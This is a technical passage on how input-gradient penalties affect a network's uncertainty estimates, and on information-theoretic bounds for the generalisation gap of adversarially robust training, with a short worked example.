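Very small input gradients can also make it harder for a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) measure uncertainty by how far an input's features lie from the typical features of each class. A network that is insensitive to most changes in the input can map a strange image to the same features as a familiar one. They therefore used a two-sided penalty, which also lengthens gradients that are too short.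 In a two-dimensional test, a one-sided penalty gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative because the penalty does not control sensitivity in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

### Bounds for the worst-case loss

Robustness on training images does not guarantee robustness on new ones, so robust training also has a generalisation gap, which is the expected worst-case loss on new data minus the average worst-case loss on the training data. Xu and Raginsky's proof applies to this gap unchanged, because the worst-case loss still depends on one set of parameters and one example. If the loss counts errors as 0 or 1, its sub-Gaussian constant is still 0.5.

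The theorem of Pensia and colleagues then covers robust training with injected noise, because it allows any update of limited length, including a gradient computed on perturbed images. In the worked example with $L=1$, the bound of 0.22 therefore applies to both the robust gap and the ordinary gap.

However, robust training may make the parameter updates larger and so raise the bound. If an image's correct class has a probability of 0.95 and a perturbation lowers it to 0.73, the factor $p-y$ in the gradient becomes more than five times as large in magnitude. An input-gradient penalty does not require training on perturbed images, but its derivative with respect to the parameters is added to the update. The penalty can make the network less sensitive to its inputs while increasing both the size of the updates and the information-theoretic bound.
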